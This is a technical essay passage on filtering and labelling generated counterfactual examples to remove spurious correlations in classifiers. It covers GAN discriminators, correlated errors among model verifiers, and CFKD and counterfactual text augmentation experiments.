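Suppose a generator makes all four groups of tank and forest photographs equally often, and every picture is flawless. A developer would want this because brightness would no longer predict the label. The table shows the formula's results for the milder version of the data, which has 50 exceptions.

| Group | Share of real photographs | Share of generated photographs | $D$ | $D/(1-D)$ |
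|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, tank | 47.5% | 25% | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| Dark, tank | 2.5% | 25% | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Bright, forest | 2.5% | 25% | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Dark, forest | 47.5% | 25% | 0.66 | 1.9 |

A threshold of 0.5 discards every dark tank and every bright forest, so all the remaining tanks are bright and all the remaining forests are dark. The filtered data is more biased than the original photographs because the filter removes their exceptions along with the generator's counterfactuals.

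A gentler rule keeps some low-scoring pictures at random. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) accepts each picture with a probability proportional to $D/(1-D)$, which for an ideal discriminator equals $p_{\text{data}}/p_{\text{gen}}$. The largest ratio here is 1.9, so the rule accepts every bright tank and $0.1/1.9$, or 5.3%, of the dark ones. Of 1,000 generated pictures it keeps about 526, of which 26 are dark. That is 5%, the same share as in the original data, so the filter restores the 95% correlation.

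Azadi and colleagues designed their method to make the output of a flawed GAN match its training data. They point out that a fixed threshold fails at this because it removes pictures that the generator merely makes too often. On a test with 25 clusters of points, their method raised the share of good samples from 70% to 90% without losing any cluster. But a developer who generates counterfactual examples wants to depart from the training data, so a more effective filter of this kind does more harm.

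*Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) raises a different objection, that rejection sampling wastes samples and can only keep what the generator already makes. Its method uses the discriminator's gradient to modify the samples instead. With the tank photographs, this would probably brighten the dark tanks.

In the extreme version of the data, a dark tank scores $0/(0+0.25)=0$. Both rules then discard it every time, however good the picture is.

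### Letting the exceptions through

The simplest remedy is a lower threshold. In the milder version, a threshold of 0.05 keeps all four groups and still rejects a tank floating above the trees, which scores 0 because it never occurs in the real data. This works in theory, but a real discriminator would have to learn the difference between rare and impossible from only 25 dark tanks. In the extreme version, a dark tank and a floating tank both score 0, so no threshold can separate them.

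Also training the discriminator on photographs from other places helps more. If 30% of all the real tank pictures are now dark, with the forests changing to match, a dark tank scores $0.15/0.40$, or about 0.38. The added photographs don't need labels, because they serve only as examples of real pictures. But someone still has to collect pictures in which the correlation is weaker, and the developer could also use those pictures to look for the bias directly, by training classifiers that disagree on them.

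Developers can also change how often the discriminator receives each example. *Self-Diagnosing GAN* (2021) trains a GAN more often on underrepresented examples. This distorts the proportions of the GAN's output, so the method restores them by rejection sampling with a second discriminator trained on the original proportions. A developer generating counterfactual examples would want to skip that last step. If all four groups appeared equally often in the discriminator's real data, each group would score 0.5 and only visible faults would lower a picture's score. However, reweighting cannot help when a group has no examples.

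Another option is to judge features separately. One discriminator could receive only the overall brightness, and another could receive the picture with its brightness standardised. Half of the real photographs are dark and half contain tanks, and the same is true of the generated ones, so a dark tank scores 0.5 on both tests. This works even in the extreme version. But somebody has to choose brightness as the feature to separate, which comes close to knowing the answer in advance. Separate judgements also miss faults in how features combine, such as noon shadows at night.

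The last remedy is to use a model pretrained on a broad range of photographs. If the developer uses this model only to supply features, and trains a small real-or-generated classifier on those features with the 1,000 tank photographs, the formula still applies. The features will represent both tanks and brightness, so the small classifier can learn that dark tanks are rare. To avoid this, the developer has to use the pretrained model's own estimate of how plausible an image is, without fitting it to the biased photographs. That should work for dark tanks, but it is less likely to work for an unusual medical scan, which may be as rare in the broad collection as in the narrow one.

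### How real discriminators behave

Real discriminators learn from a limited number of pictures, and some hardly generalise at all. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced BigGAN, tested its discriminators on real ImageNet photographs. They were right on more than 98% of the training photographs but on only 50–55% of held-out ones. The paper concluded that the discriminators had memorised the training set, but did not consider this a defect, because the purpose of a GAN's discriminator is to provide a useful training signal for the generator.

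This would be a serious defect in a filter, which would throw out about half of all new real photographs. *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*, an online discussion of the result, described the figure as puzzling, because a discriminator that had simply memorised its training photographs should reject nearly everything else and score close to 0%. The person who raised the point came to think that such a network behaves more or less arbitrarily on anything outside its training data and the generator's output. If so, whether it accepted or rejected a dark tank would mean very little.

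A discriminator trained specifically for filtering should do better than this. Azadi and colleagues stop training when performance on held-out data stops improving, and they hope that the resulting discriminator can tell good samples from bad ones even when neither could occur in the real data. That ability would be the right one for dark tanks in the extreme version, but they present it as a hypothesis, which they checked mainly by looking at pictures.

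Pretrained features reduce memorisation. *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trained small discriminators on top of frozen networks such as CLIP. With 1,000 face photographs for training, one of these discriminators recognised held-out real faces more accurately than a standard one, which overfitted despite training on randomly altered copies of each photograph. With 10,000 cat photographs, the method produced pictures about as good as those of a standard GAN trained on 1.6 million. Pretrained features don't solve the problem in the table, though, because a discriminator that generalises well will also generalise the correlation between tanks and brightness.

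Discriminators can also have biases that don't directly reflect how often something appears in their training data. Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) studied the discriminator of StyleGAN3, a widely used face generator, in *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*. Its scores rose steadily with a photograph's brightness, although very bright photographs were uncommon in its training data. The 100 training pictures with the lowest scores were all dark, and raters judged none of the faces in the top 100 to be Black. In a second set of photographs, men with long hair scored lower than men with short hair, and Black men with long hair scored lowest of all.

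Used as a filter, this discriminator would tend to discard darkened pictures for being dark. It would also tend to discard images of long-haired men generated to break a correlation between hair length and gender. The rarity of long-haired men may explain the second effect, but Grissom and colleagues suggest that the cause may be long hair hiding the contours of the face.

### Why a perfect generator adds nothing

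A better generator wouldn't necessarily solve these problems. *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2017) proves that an imperfect generator is needed for good results in one method of semi-supervised learning, where a few examples have labels and many don't. In this method, one network serves as both classifier and discriminator. It has $K$ outputs for the real classes and one more for "generated", and it learns to assign labelled examples to their class, unlabelled examples to any real class, and generated examples to the extra one.

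They first show that a generator that matches the data exactly does not guarantee an improvement. For example, the small tank classifier gave the darkened photograph of a tank a 7.6% probability of "tank" and 92.4% of "forest". With a perfect generator, the best possible answer to "real or generated?" is 50% for every picture. The classifier can reach it by halving its original outputs, to 3.8% for "tank" and 46.2% for "forest", and giving the other 50% to "generated". This fully satisfies the new part of the training objective but leaves the bias unchanged.

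The second result describes a generator that does help, because it makes only pictures that fall in the gaps between the classes in the network's internal representation. The network has to classify everything in the gaps as "generated", which pushes the boundary between the real classes into the gaps and away from the real examples. Dai and colleagues trained a generator roughly like this and obtained the best results at the time on three standard image datasets. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) explains that their objective penalises generated pictures that a separate model rates as too likely under the real data, whereas a realism filter rejects the pictures that look too unlikely.

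The theorem applies to a design in which generated pictures never receive a real class. Counterfactual examples are useful because they do receive one, so the theorem has limited bearing on them. A generator that filled the gap between bright tanks and dark forests might well produce dark tanks, but the network would learn to label them "generated", not "tank". The second result also assumes that the network's internal features already separate the classes. A network that relies on brightness would represent dark tanks much like dark forests, so this assumption excludes the bias in question.

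Here too, matching the data and improving the classifier are different goals. *Semi-supervised Learning using Adversarial Training with Good and Bad Samples* (2019) pursues both with two generators. Realistic labeled images serve as extra training examples, and unrealistic ones push the decision boundary into the gaps between classes.

### Judging the label

A realism filter will accept a realistic photograph of a dark, empty forest even when it is labeled "tank". A discriminator can also take the intended content into account. *Correcting Diffusion Generation through Resampling* (2023) trains one on pictures together with their captions, but warns that it may still miss certain errors, such as an object in the caption that is missing from the picture.

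In *Triple Generative Adversarial Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) argue that one network shouldn't both spot fakes and predict classes. If the generator is good, that network would have to be unsure whether a picture is real while being confident about its class. Their system, Triple-GAN, uses a separate classifier, and its discriminator judges whether a picture and a label form a real pair.

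An ideal discriminator of pairs can check labels if the data contain exceptions. Suppose that dark tanks make up 25% of the generated pictures and that the teacher labels 60% of them "tank" and the rest "forest". The correct pair, a dark tank labeled "tank", makes up 2.5% of the real data and 15% of the generated data, so it scores $0.025/0.175$, or 0.14. The incorrect pair, a dark tank labeled "forest", never occurs in the real data and scores 0. In the extreme version of the data, neither pair occurs, so both score 0 and the discriminator can't distinguish the correct label from the incorrect one.

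Triple-GAN also shows how a filter can pick up the classifier's bias. Li and colleagues found that the discriminator may memorise the few labelled examples and reject other real ones. To prevent this, they had the classifier label some unlabelled pictures, then gave the discriminator these picture-label pairs as real. They accepted the error this added because their classifier soon became accurate. A classifier that relied on brightness would label the dark tanks "forest", and the discriminator would then learn to treat such pairs as real.

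### How much a label filter helps

Suppose that 60% of the generated labels are right, and that a filter keeps 90% of the examples with right labels and 30% of those with wrong ones. Among the survivors, the share with right labels is

$$\frac{0.6\times0.9}{0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.3}=\frac{0.54}{0.66}\approx 82\%.$$

If the filter shares the classifier's bias so fully that it keeps right and wrong labels at the same rate, filtering reduces the number of examples without improving their quality, and the figure stays at 60%.

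Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when such a filter is good enough. They call the two rates $\phi$, for right labels, and $\psi$, for wrong ones. In a simplified setting with a linear classifier and unlimited generated data, they prove that training on the survivors succeeds completely if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

$$p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi},$$

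and that above this point the classifier learns the exact opposite of the truth. For the filter above, $p_\star$ is 75%. For one that keeps right and wrong labels equally often, it is 50%. These are the points at which wrong labels begin to outnumber right ones among the survivors.

A biased teacher's mistakes are concentrated in certain groups, so filtering can be less effective than the gap between 40% and 75% suggests. For example, a teacher might label 1,000 generated pictures, 250 in each group, and get every bright tank and dark forest right but only 20% of the dark tanks and bright forests. Overall, 60% of the labels are right, as before. The table shows what remains after each filter. The last filter, which shares the teacher's bias, keeps 90% of the bright tanks and dark forests. Among the dark tanks and bright forests, it keeps 90% of the wrong labels but only 30% of the right ones.

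| Filter | Right labels, all survivors | Right labels, exceptions only | Survivors that fit "bright means tank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 90% |
| Keeps 90% of right and 30% of wrong labels | 82% | 43% | 86% |
| Keeps 90% of right and 10% of wrong labels | 93% | 69% | 84% |
| Shares the teacher's bias | 57% | 8% | 96% |

With the second filter, 82% of the surviving labels are right, but the brightness rule fits 86% of them, so a classifier that fits the survivors as closely as possible will still follow brightness. A developer can also detect this problem by applying Feng and colleagues' formula to the exceptions alone, since 80% of their labels are wrong and the limit is 75%. To favour the tank rule, a filter must keep right labels among the exceptions more than four times as often as wrong ones, and the average over all examples doesn't show whether it does.

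Feng and colleagues also tested filters on real tasks. They trained a network to compute eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterises a matrix, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 1% of the truth. The network's single best guess was correct for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was correct for 60.4% of matrices, but the network often failed to pick out a correct one, and the candidate it rated most probable was correct for only 19.2%.

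In a second test, Feng and colleagues had the language model Llama-2 write news summaries and retrained it on a selection of them. Selection by Llama-3, which writes better summaries, worked no better than random selection, whereas Llama-2's own selection improved the results. This is evidence against the idea that a stronger or more independent model always makes a better filter. The researchers think that Llama-2 favoured summaries that were easy to learn from, and the selection also drew on articles that had not been in its original training data. For a biased classifier, however, the easy examples are the bright tanks and dark forests that fit its bias.

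### Why two models make the same mistakes

Two classifiers trained on the same 1,000 photographs will probably share the bias, even with different random seeds. A shared architecture makes this more likely, since a feature that is easy for one network to learn is usually easy for another of the same design. And if both start from the same pretrained network, neither can easily recover a detail that its features don't represent.

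*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 language models made the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong answers. In a larger comparison of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. In that comparison, sharing a developer raised the rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even after accounting for developer and architecture.

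Suppose a second model answers every question itself, and the developer keeps only the labels on which it agrees with the teacher. Say it is right on 90% of the questions the teacher got right and on half of those the teacher got wrong. If the two models' wrong answers match 60% of the time, the second model confirms $0.5\times0.6=30\%$ of the teacher's mistakes, as in the first calculation, and 82% of the surviving labels are right. If wrong answers matched only by chance, it would confirm 17% of the mistakes, and 89% of the surviving labels would be right. With only two classes, such as "tank" and "forest", two wrong answers always match, so the filter confirms half the mistakes and only 73% of the surviving labels are right.

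A developer can try to measure the overlap before relying on a filter. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency,

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of examples on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two classifiers that both follow brightness are each 95% accurate on the milder tank data, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$. They agree on every photograph, which makes $k=1$, the highest possible value. On the extreme version they are both 100% accurate, and the formula becomes $0/0$. Without exceptions, nobody can measure whether the filter shares the bias.

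Goel and colleagues extended the measure to account for the models' probabilities and which wrong answer they chose. Language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate. A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels gained more when the two models differed more. Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

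A model that checks its own answers is the extreme case. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that process both images and text. Each model answered questions about medical images and then judged the answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. A checker that accepted wrong labels at that rate and kept 90% of right ones would raise the share of right labels only from 60% to 66%. For all six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were also higher when the answer was the model's own, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5 after adjustment for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were.

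Hiding the original answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't work well, because the model repeated the same error or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. They had the model identify a specific visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then look for that detail without knowing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had previously accepted, but also rejected 12.1% of the right ones. For the tanks, the equivalent would be to ask whether there are caterpillar tracks between the trees instead of whether the photograph shows a tank.

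Asking several times helps only to the extent that the errors are independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined a checker's mistakes on groups of eight answers that a small language model gave to the same question. The mistakes had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight carried as much information about the checker's errors as

$$\frac{8}{1+7\times0.53}\approx1.7$$

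independent answers. In simulations for *VStress* (2026), a majority vote of five verdicts raised accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, from 66% to 77% when the errors were independent. It reached only 71% when the errors had a common cause in the prompt, and fell to 65% when they lined up in the most damaging way.

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) shows that when a whole family of critics shares a blind spot, cross-checking cannot reduce errors below a certain level. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) finds a similar limit for repeated checks and recommends first measuring the correlation between checks by running the checker twice on known mistakes. If the correlation is high, it advises using a different family of models or a different source of evidence instead of adding more checks. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026)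 found that, in an artificial setting, four checkers with separate blind spots, any one of which could reject an answer, cut the blind-spot rate from 0.76 to 0.40.

An edited photograph can also be checked against the original. A program can compare the two to see whether the tank's outline is still in place and only the brightness has changed. It doesn't have to decide what either picture shows, but it does have to be told which part of the picture is the tank.

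## Experiments with retraining on filtered counterfactuals

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which uses a teacher to separate true from false counterfactuals, comes closest to running the whole loop on images. Bender and colleagues tested it on five datasets, the simplest of which closely resembles the tank example. Each picture shows a small square on a plain background. The label depends on the square's brightness, and the background's brightness is the spurious feature.

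The other collections are more realistic. In one set of celebrity portraits, the researchers pasted in a copyright tag that was usually more opaque on smiling faces. In another, blond hair was correlated with gender. A third collection contains tissue samples from two hospitals whose images differ in colour, with most of the tumours coming from one hospital. The last contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles and has a natural correlation. Growing follicles are usually larger, but size doesn't determine a follicle's stage. For each of the other four collections, the researchers selected 1,000 images in which the spurious feature matched the label 98% of the time.

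### Four kinds of teacher

CFKD's generator, SCE, uses a diffusion model to keep the edits realistic, so CFKD has no separate discriminator. CFKD adds false counterfactuals to the training data with their original labels and retrains the classifier.

The published descriptions differ on what happens to true counterfactuals. In one, they also join the training data, with the new label. Two of the same researchers, Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, discarded them in the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* because true counterfactuals mostly fall into groups that are already large.

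Bender and colleagues compared four teachers. The first, which they used for most experiments, is an "oracle", a classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation. CFKD discards the edited image if the oracle agrees with the biased classifier's new answer, and adds it otherwise. The second teacher is a person who looks at each pair and decides whether to add the edited image.

The third teacher is a program that knows which pixels show the core feature. It computes

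$$\sum_i M_i\,|x_i-\tilde x_i|,$$

where $x_i$ and $\tilde x_i$ are pixel $i$ before and after the edit, and $M_i$ is 1 inside the core feature and −1 outside it. Suppose a photograph has 10,000 pixels, of which a tank covers 300. Darkening every pixel by 0.5 gives $150-4{,}850=-4{,}700$. The negative sum means that most of the change lies outside the tank, so the program treats the edit as a false counterfactual. Changing only the tank's pixels by the same amount gives 150, which indicates a true one.

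The fourth teacher accepts or rejects each edited image at random. In a test on the squares with a weaker correlation, the oracle improved the classifier most. The person and the mask program also improved it, but the random teacher reduced its performance to chance.

Bender and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from having more images. The experiment with a random teacher is only partial evidence for this, because the random teacher also adds wrong labels. When an edit really turns a dark square bright, the random teacher will often accept the image with the label "dark". The experiment therefore shows that bad labels can ruin the classifier, but it doesn't test the effect of extra images with correct labels.

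A separate baseline is a better test of that question. It used the same diffusion model to produce variations of the training images without regard to the classifier's weaknesses. This helped on two of the five collections and made no difference on the other three.

### Results on images

The table gives average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four groups. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature scores about 50%. RR-ClArC, the strongest competitor overall, uses group labels to find the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the spurious feature. It then retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction.

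| Method | Squares | Smiling | Blond hair | Tumours | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.1% | 51.3% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| Diffusion variations | 54.9% | 63.1% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| Group DRO | 61.3% | 56.3% | 73.0% | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.6% | 68.7% | 74.5% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| CFKD with an oracle | 94.5% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

Bender and colleagues say this comparison put CFKD at a disadvantage because the competing correction methods received perfect group labels. But CFKD received an oracle that had learned the task from data without the correlation, and a developer with such an oracle could use it as the classifier. The oracle stands in for a human expert, so the results show how well CFKD transfers an expert's knowledge, assuming the expert can judge thousands of edited images as consistently as the oracle does.

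CFKD also worked on the squares and the smiling faces when the correlation was perfect, which is the extreme version of the tank data. DFR and RR-ClArC can't run in that case because some groups are empty. CFKD's success is consistent with the two-worlds argument because the oracle had learned from data that broke the correlation.

CFKD still improved the classifiers when there was no planted correlation. Bender and colleagues suggest it was removing other, unknown biases. A simpler explanation is that the classifier was learning from an oracle trained on more data. If so, some of the improvement in the table may also have little to do with the planted bias.

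The generator matters as much as the teacher, because a teacher can only correct a bias that appears in the edits it receives. With ACE instead of SCE, accuracy on the smiling faces was almost the same, at 79.4%, but there was no improvement on the squares or the tumours. Another generator, FastDiME, reached 88.1% on the squares but lowered accuracy on the tumours from 55.3% to 50.8%.

Pretraining reduced the benefit of CFKD but did not eliminate it. A tumour classifier built on UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue images, improved from 70.6% to 75.2% with CFKD, whereas the classifier trained from scratch had gained 23 points.

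### Fewer judgements for the teacher

A person can't easily judge thousands of edited images for every new classifier. Bender and Morik combined CFKD with the first version of DiDAE, which edits one direction in a pretrained model's representation at a time. If each direction changes only one feature, a person can judge each direction once instead of every image. For example, with four directions, ten classifiers and 100 edits per direction for each classifier, a person makes four judgements instead of 4,000.

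CFKD was only slightly less accurate with DiDAE than with SCE, reaching 91.9% compared with 94.5% on the squares and 78.3% compared with 79.1% on blond hair. CFKD with DiDAE also improved classifiers that consist of a single layer on top of a frozen pretrained model, raising accuracy from 73.4% to 92.4% on the squares and from 55.0% to 72.3% on blond hair. Deleting the spurious direction from the representation gave lower accuracy, 87.6% and 66.8%. Bender and Morik think this is because pretrained models store the same information in several directions, and editing the image changes all of them.

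The squares experiment was made much easier by its "pretrained" model, which had learned to output the square's horizontal and vertical position, its brightness and the background's brightness. The spurious feature was one of these four quantities, which the researchers had already separated and labelled. Even the variant that finds its directions without labels used this representation. The portrait experiment, which used CLIP, is closer to what a developer would face. The single-layer classifiers improved almost as much there as on the squares, but the classifier trained from scratch gained only 4 points, compared with 41 on the squares.

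### Classes with few examples

A spurious correlation can also arise by chance when a class has few examples. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a feature that is present in half of all images, whatever their class. The probability that it is present in all $n$ examples of a rare class, or absent from all of them, is

$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^n=2^{1-n}.$$

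With ten examples, this probability is 1 in 512, so about two of 1,000 irrelevant features would match the rare class perfectly. Examples of the common class can show that such a feature is uninformative, but adding too many makes training less stable.

With 100 examples, a perfect match is practically impossible, but weaker coincidences remain. About 6% of irrelevant features would appear in at least 60 or at most 40 of the 100 examples. A classifier that combines many of these weak clues could still learn something useless.

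Hackstein and Bender tested CFKD with an oracle trained on larger, better-balanced data and generated counterfactuals for 1,000 images. They compared CFKD with balanced batches, in which both classes appear equally often, and with focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples the classifier already gets right. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Task | Rare and common examples | Balanced batches | Focal loss | CFKD |
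|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 100 and 1,000 | 77.6 | 83.3 | 89.6 |
| Smiling | 200 and 6,000 | 87.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |
| Gender | 100 and 1,000 | 80.1 | 85.7 | 88.1 |
| Gender | 200 and 6,000 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 90.2 |
| Tumours | 100 and 1,000 | 87.8 | 90.6 | 92.0 |
| Tumours | 200 and 6,000 | 91.5 | 90.9 | 91.5 |

CFKD helped most when data were scarce, and on the larger tumour set it did no better than balanced batches. Removing shortcuts may not have caused the gains, because CFKD was also the only method that received labels from an oracle with better training data. Those labels might have helped even on images that revealed no bias. A fairer baseline would have the oracle label 1,000 generated images chosen without regard to the classifier's mistakes.

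### Training on labels that look wrong

In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) use no teacher. They edit each image towards a chosen class and label it with that class, even if the image still shows something else. For example, they edit a photograph of a waterbird until the classifier predicts "landbird", then add it to the new training set with the label "landbird". They train a second classifier only on the edited images and test it on ordinary images with their true labels.

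For an image $x$ and a target label $\tilde y$, the edited image is the $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+\gamma\,L(x',\tilde y)-\tau\,\hat q(x',\tilde y)+\beta\,\|x'-x\|_0.$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second, $L$, is low when the classifier gives the target label, and $\hat q$ estimates how typical the image is of the target class. The last term counts how many values have changed, so it favours edits confined to a small part of the image. The settings $\gamma$, $\tau$ and $\beta$ determine how much each term matters.

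In the earlier example, labelling a darkened tank "forest" made the small tank classifier slightly worse. Sadiku and colleagues instead choose the target labels at random, so a bright photograph of a tank is as likely to get the target "tank" as "forest", and so is a photograph of a dark forest. In the new training set, neither the original photograph's brightness nor whether it showed a tank predicts the label. Only the edits predict it, so the second classifier has to learn from what they added or removed.

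The method would be much riskier if the label were always the opposite of the true one. Every slightly altered tank would then be labeled "forest", and the classifier could learn to classify tanks as forest.

Random labels alone don't remove the bias, because the edits still come from the biased classifier. The shortest edit that changes the small tank classifier's prediction alters brightness six times as much as it alters the tank, so brightness would be six times as strongly linked to the new labels. A second classifier trained on these edits would probably have the same bias.

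The results on Waterbirds fit this reasoning. Worst-group accuracy was 65.0% with ordinary training and 76.1% with the full objective. Three kinds of edit without the plausibility and sparsity terms gave between 56.6% and 63.0%, although they also used random targets. Overall accuracy was 86.5% with the full objective, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training. On a second dataset, in which big dogs usually appear outdoors and small dogs indoors, the full objective gave higher overall accuracy than the other edits but slightly lower accuracy than ordinary training.

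Sadiku and colleagues show heat maps in which the second classifier focuses on the bird instead of the background, but they don't prove why plausible edits work better. The penalty on the number of altered values may be part of the reason, since a bird usually covers fewer pixels than the scene behind it.

If that is right, the method assumes that the core feature covers fewer pixels than the spurious one. Darkening a photograph changes every pixel, so the penalty would steer the edits away from brightness and towards the tank. Favouring features that cover few pixels would be harmful in CFKD, where the edits need to expose the bias, and Bender and colleagues list it among the faults of other generators.

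### A comparison of correction methods

Delzer and Bender's April 2026 reproducibility study compares CFKD with four other methods. Two of them, Group DRO and RR-ClArC, appeared in the first table. The other two are P-ClArC, which removes the spurious direction from the network's representation, and DFR, which retrains only the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. The study uses the five collections above. For each one except the follicles, it adds a second version in which only one of the four groups is rare, for nine tests in total.

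Averaging the results over the nine tests gives the following ranking.

| Method | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine tests and the second highest in two. Its lead over RR-ClArC was much smaller on the worst group, where a learned bias lowers accuracy most. In the remaining test, on the second version of the tumour data, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the edited tissue images and couldn't find the cause. They note that it is hard to tell what a good edit should look like without expert knowledge.

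The study is not an independent replication, since both researchers helped write the earlier CFKD paper. On the five tests that the two papers share, the figures for CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC are identical, but some others changed. On the follicles, the uncorrected classifier rose from 65.9% to 72.5% and DFR from 73.3% to 82.7%, which reduced CFKD's lead over the next-best method from 4.1 points to 1.2.

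The conditions were also unusually hard for the methods compared with CFKD. Except in the follicle data, each rare group had eight training images and only two validation images, so choosing settings by validation accuracy was often close to guesswork. DFR had to reuse training images, although its inventors recommend separate data for this step. The classifier usually already got those images right, so DFR had almost no errors to learn from. Delzer and Bender acknowledge these limits, and that they tested only one network design, two-class image tasks and one planted bias at a time.

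The study also tested whether a method called SpRAy could find the groups automatically. SpRAy makes a heat map for each image, showing which parts influenced the classifier, and then clusters similar heat maps. A classifier that sometimes uses the watermark and sometimes the mouth should produce two clusters. The study tested no other detection methods, so it doesn't rank SpRAy against alternatives.

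SpRAy labelled the squares almost perfectly, but it did much worse on realistic images. Of the non-smiling faces it assigned to the rare group, only 20% belonged there. For blond hair, SpRAy produced no usable labels because its clusters often followed background colour instead of gender. In the tumour images, it picked out a black bar that appeared by chance in only one class. The background colour and the black bar may be real biases, but they weren't the ones the researchers had planted.

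Automatic clustering rarely produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand, already knowing which bias they were looking for. Errors in these labels affected the correction. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% on the follicles, worse than with no correction.

### Counterfactual text

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had workers reverse the opinion in 2,440 film reviews. Each rewrite took about five minutes and cost 65 cents. The researchers inspected the rewrites and rejected about 2%. The whole project, which included a similar collection of sentence pairs, cost $10,778.

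An older kind of language network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on other original reviews but only 55.7% on rewritten ones. After training on both kinds, it scored 81.7% on original reviews and 92.0% on rewritten ones. A film's genre also stopped predicting the label, because each film now appeared with both a favourable and an unfavourable review. When trained only on the original reviews, BERT, which is pretrained, had a smaller drop in score on the rewritten ones.

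Training on both original and edited examples also meant training on more text. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) controlled for this using sentence pairs labeled for whether the second sentence follows from the first. Adding edited pairs improved performance on unfamiliar data, but adding a similar number of ordinary pairs improved it just as much. The edited pairs could also make a model less reliable on difficult test cases.

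In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Nitish Joshi and He He attribute this to workers changing sentences in only a few convenient ways. They analyse a linear model in which the core features have a total strength of 1 and the spurious features are equally strong. If the edits change only some core features, with combined strength $\|\mu_1\|^2$, then training on them does more harm than adding nothing whenever

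$$\|\mu_1\|^2<\frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6}\approx0.77.$$

In this simplified case, edits that cover half of the core signal are therefore worse than no edits.

Joshi and He found a similar pattern when they trained RoBERTa on 700 sentence pairs and 700 edits that only inserted words. The model scored 79.3% on new insertions, compared with 74.9% after ordinary training. But it scored 55.0% on edits that added or removed a negation, compared with 69.3% after ordinary training. Using more kinds of edit improved accuracy on unfamiliar data even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

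The edits also strengthened an existing bias. An easy way to make one sentence contradict another is to add "not", so negation words became even more closely associated with contradiction, even though every edited sentence may have been labeled correctly. On test sentences where negation did not mean contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the edited data and 63.3% after ordinary training.

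*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger and more varied changes than the usual minimal edits. In some settings, the generated reviews worked better for training than the ones people had written.

The labels on generated text need checking, and a second model can do this. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a system by Zeng and colleagues for recognising names in text. The system replaces a name with another of the same type, such as one city with another, and keeps the sentence only if a discriminator recognises the new name correctly. The discriminator checks the label rather than how realistic the sentence is. The method improved results when labelled data were scarce and partly removed spurious links between names and the surrounding text.

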